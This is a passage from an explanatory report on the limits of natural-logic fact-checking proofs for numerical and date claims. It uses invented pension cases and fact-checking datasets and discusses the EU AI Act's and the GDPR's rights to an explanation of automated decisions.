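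Some researchers try to catch mistranslations by turning the formula back into a formal or ordinary statement and comparing it with the original. Wang and colleagues cite recent work that detects errors this way, but point out that the comparison doesn't show which unstated assumptions are justified. They suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra premises that would change its verdict, and letting a lawyer decide whether to accept them. For the clause about permitted purposes, the lawyer would have to decide only whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

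## What does the limit mean for explaining an AI decision?

A proof that can't show a calculation is a problem only when the decision depends on a calculation. Fact-checking often requires calculation, as do decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan or a pension.

### How many claims turn on numbers or dates

Annotators labelled 521 of the 2,011 FEVEROUS claims used to test *TabVer* (26%) as needing numerical reasoning. All of these 2,011 claims have tables as evidence, which raises the share. In FEVEROUS as a whole, it is only about 10%, according to *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a dataset of numerical claims from professional fact-checks.

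FEVEROUS claims are artificial, and real claims seem to involve numbers more often. V and colleagues also analysed claims from US presidential debates. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, had annotators classify 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and record how the fact-checkers had investigated them. The table's ranges cover the three parts of that dataset, which are ordered from older to newer claims.

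| Claims | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential debates, claims worth checking | the claim involves a quantity | 36% |
| AVeriTeC | the claim is numerical | 22–34% |
| AVeriTeC | the fact-checkers compared numbers | 19–31% |
| 139,926 English fact-checks collected for QuanTemp | the claim contains at least two quantities or dates | 11% |

The last figure is low because V and colleagues required each claim to contain two quantities. They did this so that names such as "Covid-19" wouldn't count, but it also removed claims with a single number. Of the claims they kept, 47% were about statistics, 27% about time, 15% about ranges and 11% about comparisons.

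These figures only approximate what natural logic can't prove. Some numerical claims need only a comparison, such as "larger than 12,000". Others contain a date that hardly matters, like the claim that the 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of an Aerosmith song. The closest measure is how often fact-checkers compared numbers, which suggests that a fifth to a third of real claims need some numerical work. That share includes simple claims that a natural logic proof could handle, but it leaves out calculations with dates.

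These claims are also harder for language models. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a fact-checking competition that devotes one of its tasks to numerical and temporal claims for this reason.

### Decisions about people

The natural logic systems described so far only check facts, but people have most need of an explanation when a decision affects them personally. The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, and Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among them. Decisions like these often apply a numerical rule to a file that contains only the raw dates and amounts, as in these invented examples:

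| Decision | Rule | What the file contains | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| job application | at least three years' experience | start and end dates of four jobs | add the durations, counting overlaps once |
| school exam | at least 50% to pass | a mark for each question | a sum and a percentage |
| loan | repayments of at most a third of income | income and a list of debts | a sum and a ratio |
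| appeal | within 30 days of the decision | two dates | count the days |

Natural logic proofs can handle some thresholds. QuanTemp includes the claim that a family of four can earn up to $88,000 and still get a health insurance subsidy. If a family's file lists its income as $80,000, the proof needs only a rule for comparing the two numbers.

### A pension application

Suppose a pension is open to people who are at least 66 and have lived in the country for at least five of the ten years before they apply. Vera applies on 1 July 2026. According to her file, she was born on 20 March 1960 and lived in the country from 1 January 2015 to 31 December 2019 and again since 1 July 2024. A system could treat her eligibility as the claim and her file as the evidence.

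| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | State after the step | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | supported | |
| Vera | Vera | equivalence | supported | none needed |
| is at least 66 | born on 20 March 1960 | forward entailment | supported | **asserted, not shown** |
| has lived here for at least five of the last ten years | lived here from 1 January 2015 to 31 December 2019 and since 1 July 2024 | forward entailment | supported | **asserted, not shown** |

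The verdict is correct, but the proof leaves out most of the reasoning. The step about Vera's age depends on the date of her application, which appears in neither phrase. The step about residence requires a longer calculation:

1. The ten years before the application run from 1 July 2016 to 30 June 2026.
2. Vera's first stay began before this period, so only the part from 1 July 2016 counts. That part lasted three years and six months.
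3. Her second stay falls entirely within the period and adds two years.
4. The total is five years and six months, which is more than five years.

Now suppose the system ignores the first stay because it began more than ten years before the application. It counts only two years, assigns alternation in the last step and refuses the pension. The proof differs from the previous one only in its last relation and verdict.

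Vera could learn from this proof that she failed the residence condition, not the age condition. She could check the dates and correct any wrong one with a lease or a passport stamp. She could also object that the last relation is wrong, but only after doing the calculation herself.

Vera could not tell from the proof what the system did wrong, or which objection to make. The system would have produced the same proof whether it ignored her first stay or counted only her longest one, which lasted three and a half years within the period. Ignoring the first stay is a plain mistake, but counting only the longest could be a deliberate reading of the rule as requiring five continuous years, and she would need a legal argument to challenge that.

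A different residence rule could avoid the problem. If the rule only required Vera to have lived in the country throughout the past year, the phrase "since 1 July 2024" would be enough, because she could see at a glance that the past year falls within that period.

### A refusal that looks like missing information

Suppose Paul, who is 60 and has lived in the country for two years, applies for the same pension. He fails both conditions, so both steps are alternations. The first moves the verdict automaton to "refuted" and the second to "not enough information", as in the proof about North Vietnam. The pension office might then ask Paul for more documents, although none could help him. Someone who failed only one condition would get a clear refusal.

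A system can prevent this by writing a separate proof for each condition and refusing the pension if either proof ends in "refuted", as TabVer does with the parts of a claim. But "not enough information" could still mean either that the file lacks a date, which Paul could supply, or that it contains everything needed for a calculation the system can't do. Kekatos and colleagues list a related confusion, between "refuted" and "unsupported", among the field's open problems.

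In the second situation, the system should abstain and tell the user that the claim is outside its range. To do this, it first has to recognise such claims. V and colleagues' filter uses a sentence's grammar to find quantities, and they judged it 95% accurate on a sample of 1,000 claims. A similar filter could flag "at least five of the last ten years" before the system writes a proof, although it would also flag simple comparisons that natural logic can handle.

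Kekatos and colleagues also describe conformal prediction, a statistical way to decide when to abstain. It uses past cases to set a threshold that, with a chosen probability, keeps the error rate among answered cases below a chosen level. This works only if new cases resemble the past ones, so a change in the pension rules could invalidate the threshold.

### A calculation inside one relation

In Vera's proof, as in the one about *Oliver Twist*, the deciding step looks the same whether the hidden calculation is right or wrong, so the reader has to trust the model. Even recent models make mistakes with numbers. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, made true claims false by changing their numbers. In one example, a model without special training accepted the claim that US unemployment had fallen to six percent in February 2020, although the evidence gave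 the rate as 3.5%.

GPT-5.4 Pro correctly classified 74.0% of the altered claims as false. Most of its errors came from two unusual kinds of alteration. It classified as false only 17% of the claims in which symbols had replaced the number and 39% of those with an inverted value. For the other four kinds, such as a random new number or a false range, it was right 86% to 93% of the time.

Training on altered claims raised a small model's accuracy to 98.7%. Such training makes a hidden calculation more likely to be right, but it wouldn't help Vera find the mistake in hers.

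A better solution is to have a separate program do the calculation and mark the step as computed, with its inputs and result. If Vera's proof contained "computed total: 2 years, from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2026", she would see that her first stay was missing. TabVer marks its sums and counts this way, but has no functions for dates. A system that can't show a calculation could at least label the relation as the model's judgement.

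### A complete proof of a false claim

A proof can also cover every word of a claim, match every number and still be wrong. One claim in QuanTemp is that, under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence is that the plan would impose an average increase of $794 on only 8 million households earning up to $86,100. A system could write this proof:

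| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | supported |
| under the Republican plan | if enacted, the Republican plan | equivalence | supported |
| US families making $86,000 | households earning up to $86,100 | forward entailment | supported |
| see an average tax increase of $794 | an average tax increase of $794 | equivalence | supported |

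The claim is false because the evidence is about only 8 million households, 6.5% of the nearly 122 million in the lower income groups. The proof left out the words "only 8 million", which the rules allow because a proof must cover the whole claim but can skip parts of the evidence. Without those words, the second relation seems reasonable, since whatever applies to all households earning up to $86,100 also applies to families making $86,000.

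The claim is difficult for other methods too. V and colleagues compared three of these methods on it, and one returned "false" while two returned "conflicting". A natural logic system could reduce such errors by warning the reader whenever the evidence contains a number or quantifier that no proof step uses.

Correct arithmetic doesn't prevent this kind of error if the system chooses the wrong data. Strong and Vlachos discuss a 2021 claim by Boris Johnson that has to be checked against figures for Britain's emissions and economy. Gemini 2.5 Pro used data from 1990 to 2019 and found support for the claim. The annotators used data up to 2020, because the older figures left out the effect of the pandemic.

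The system could also pass the claim to a solver. Someone would then have to specify which families the claim is about, which might expose the problem. But the solver could prove a mistranslated claim just as easily, and many public claims don't state their period, population or measure.

A pension rule suits a solver better than a politician's claim does. The law already specifies most of these details, and the same formula applies to every applicant, so lawyers could check the translation once. Each new public claim needs a new translation.

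### Sound verdicts that still mislead

Readers can draw false conclusions from a claim even when its proof is correct. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao raise this objection to systems including ProoFVer and Zero-NatVer in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. Their examples start from the evidence that tariffs for France will go up by 10%.

| Claim that follows from the evidence | What readers tend to infer |
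|---|---|
| Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up. | Tariffs for other countries may go up. |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up. | It is possible that they will not. |
| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up. | If interest rates do decrease, tariffs will not go up. |

Natural logic would support the first two claims by forward entailment, because each is weaker than the evidence. But the evidence doesn't support what readers infer from those claims.

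Chan and colleagues propose a remedy they call claim expansion. A language model lists what people are likely to infer from a claim, and a logic-based system checks each inference against the evidence. If three of four inferences follow, the claim scores 75%. The researchers acknowledge that the model may invent irrelevant inferences or introduce social biases.

Chan and colleagues argue that showing readers the proof and letting them judge is not enough, because many won't inspect it and those who do may not notice what the claim implies. The ProoFVer study gives some support for this, since its participants filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge.

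Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit of formal methods but consider it weaker for arithmetic claims. A true arithmetic claim can still mislead. Vera has lived in the country for five and a half of the last ten years. Saying that she has lived there for at least two of them would be true, but most people would take this to mean about two.

Designers can build some of these inferences into the relations of natural logic, as in TabVer, which treats "2 goals" as exactly two. They can only do this for inferences they have anticipated.

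The examples about tariffs are also unlike most misleading statements. *RCMN* (2026) found that most misleading cases in influential public discourse involve unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission, lost context or misattribution rather than outright fabrication. A sound proof can reveal an exaggeration, because the evidence doesn't entail the stronger claim, but not an omission if everything in the claim is true.

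Schlichtkrull and colleagues handle such claims with a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers both disagreement between sources and true claims that leave out important context. This verdict applies to 6% to 8% of the claims in AVeriTeC, but the verdict automaton has no state for it.

### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, says these organisations have to provide the explanation themselves,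 using information from the system's developer.

High-risk fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, so a pension decision like Vera's would probably qualify. However, Kekatos and colleagues note that the Act doesn't mention fact-checking systems.

It is less clear when people can use this right. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems in these fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require developers to supply information, so an organisation could argue that the right has no practical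 effect until December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people another right to an explanation, letting them ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

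| Legal demand | Could a natural logic proof meet it? |
|---|---|
| main elements of the decision | partly, because it identifies the failed condition and the evidence but not the calculation |
| role of the AI system in the procedure | no, because it doesn't describe what people did before or after the system's verdict |
| procedure and principles actually applied | only for the step from relations to verdict |
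| concise and intelligible | possibly, if the proof is short and has plain labels |
| effect of different personal data | no, if the effect depends on a hidden calculation |

The last demand is the hardest for Vera's proof to meet. She can see that forward entailment in the final step would have given her the pension, but not which dates would have produced that relation. A program that calculated her residence could show that she was three years short. Since she knows how long she has lived in the country, she would realise that the system had left out her first stay.
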